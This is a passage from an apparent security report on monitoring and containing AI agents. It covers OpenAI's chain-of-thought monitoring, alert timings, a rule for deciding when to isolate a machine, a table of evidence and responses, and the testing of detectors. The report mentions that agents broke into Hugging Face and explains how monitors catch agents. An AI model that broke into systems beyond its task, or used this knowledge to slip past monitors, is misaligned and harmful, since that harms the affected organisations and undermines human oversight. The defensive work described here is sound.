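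These results support using a model to order the queue and close low-risk alerts. An alert for a decoy or a stolen credential should still reach a person, whatever explanation the logs contain.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

In response to the July incident, OpenAI is setting up the same basic monitoring of identities, networks and control systems across all its research environments, with additional sensors on hosts. It is also adding decoys and automated programs that regularly test whether its controls still work. Separate network controls around each sandbox and each cluster are meant to keep one failure from opening a way out.

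OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake that responders made on June 27.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this judgement in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. Only an organisation that runs the agent or the model can use this kind of monitoring.

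### How quickly to respond

Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes among criminal groups in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave within four minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026). These figures cover criminal intrusions in general, so they don't measure how fast AI agents move.

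An analyst who takes 15 minutes per alert could finish before an average breakout only by starting immediately. If three other alerts are ahead in the queue, the analyst reaches a decision after an hour. OpenAI's two 30-minute periods also total an hour. Elastic advertises that its own team used agents to cut triage from 30 minutes to under three, which would be faster than the average breakout but not the fastest one.

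Automatic isolation takes seconds, but it can interrupt legitimate work. Let *p* be the probability of an intruder, *D* the damage that isolation would prevent and *H* the harm of isolating a legitimate system. Isolation is worthwhile if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* > *H*/(*H* + *D*).

Suppose isolation would prevent $50,000 of damage. The threshold is 0.4% for a laptop if isolating it costs $200 in lost work, and 67% for a payment server if isolating it costs $100,000. In the table of three signals, one signal gives a probability of 0.05%, which is too low to justify isolating either machine. Two signals are enough to justify isolating the laptop, and all three are barely enough for the server.

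Pausing a sanctioned agent is often less disruptive than isolating its host, because other programs keep running and the agent may be able to resume later. Pausing won't stop an intruder who has copied the agent's credential, so the defender also has to revoke the credential. If credential changes are automated, administrators need a tested way to regain access, since a defending agent in one of the earlier simulations locked itself out.

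The table lists evidence roughly from weak to strong. Isolating a payment server or similar system may require a person's approval, even when software can isolate other machines automatically.

| Evidence | First response | Can software act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A research agent reads a new public site | Record it | Yes; no alert needed |
| A payroll database calls a model | Immediately check the process and recent changes | No |
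| Several indicators that no permitted task explains | Investigate immediately; pause any agent involved | Yes, to pause agents or isolate laptops |
| An agent tries to contact something outside its list | Block the connection, pause the run and ask its owner | Yes |
| A process reads a credential, which someone then uses outside the task | Cancel the credential, end its sessions and isolate the machine | Yes, except on critical systems |
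| Someone uses a decoy credential | Isolate the source and search for related activity | Yes, except on critical systems |

### Testing the detectors

A defender can record sanctioned agents at work and an authorised attacking agent on an isolated copy of the network, then replay both sets of records through the live detection rules. Tsegai and colleagues used this approach to test triage agents. They replayed four days of recorded activity, in its original order, through Wazuh, which collects logs and applies detection rules. The agents could search the records but couldn't see which events belonged to the attack.

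The replay should include sanctioned tasks that the defender didn't use to set thresholds, as well as runs from before and after a model update. The defender can repeat it whenever a rule changes. But a recorded agent can't look for another route when a firewall blocks it, so the defender also needs live exercises.

Before an authorised exercise, the testers agree on the permitted targets, accounts and dates, and on how to stop. Sanctioned agents should continue their normal work so that the exercise also measures false alarms. If a person and an agent pursue the same goal on different days, the exercise can also provide the missing comparison of their fan-out. The testers should record separately the time from the first action to an alert, from the alert to a decision, and from the decision to containment.

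Smaller tests can run every day. For example, a program can attempt one forbidden connection from an agent's segment and notify staff if the connection succeeds or no alert appears. This test would reveal a firewall mistake or a failed sensor.

A detection rate means little without the number of alerts the method raised. In Canale's simulation, a set of simple rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the same rules found no attacks. The defender should fix the threshold before the test, but false alarms can still exceed the limit. With thresholds fixed in advance, each of Canale's better methods raised more than ten false alarms a day in two to four of seven test periods.

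Tests also need repeating as the company grows. When Canale increased the simulated company's staff and traffic tenfold, one method's detection rate within the limit fell from 62% to 32%. Small exercises leave a lot of uncertainty. A detector that catches all ten test intrusions could still have a true detection rate as low as about 69%.

The defender should also report results for agent hosts separately, because a company-wide figure hides how many of the false alarms come from them.
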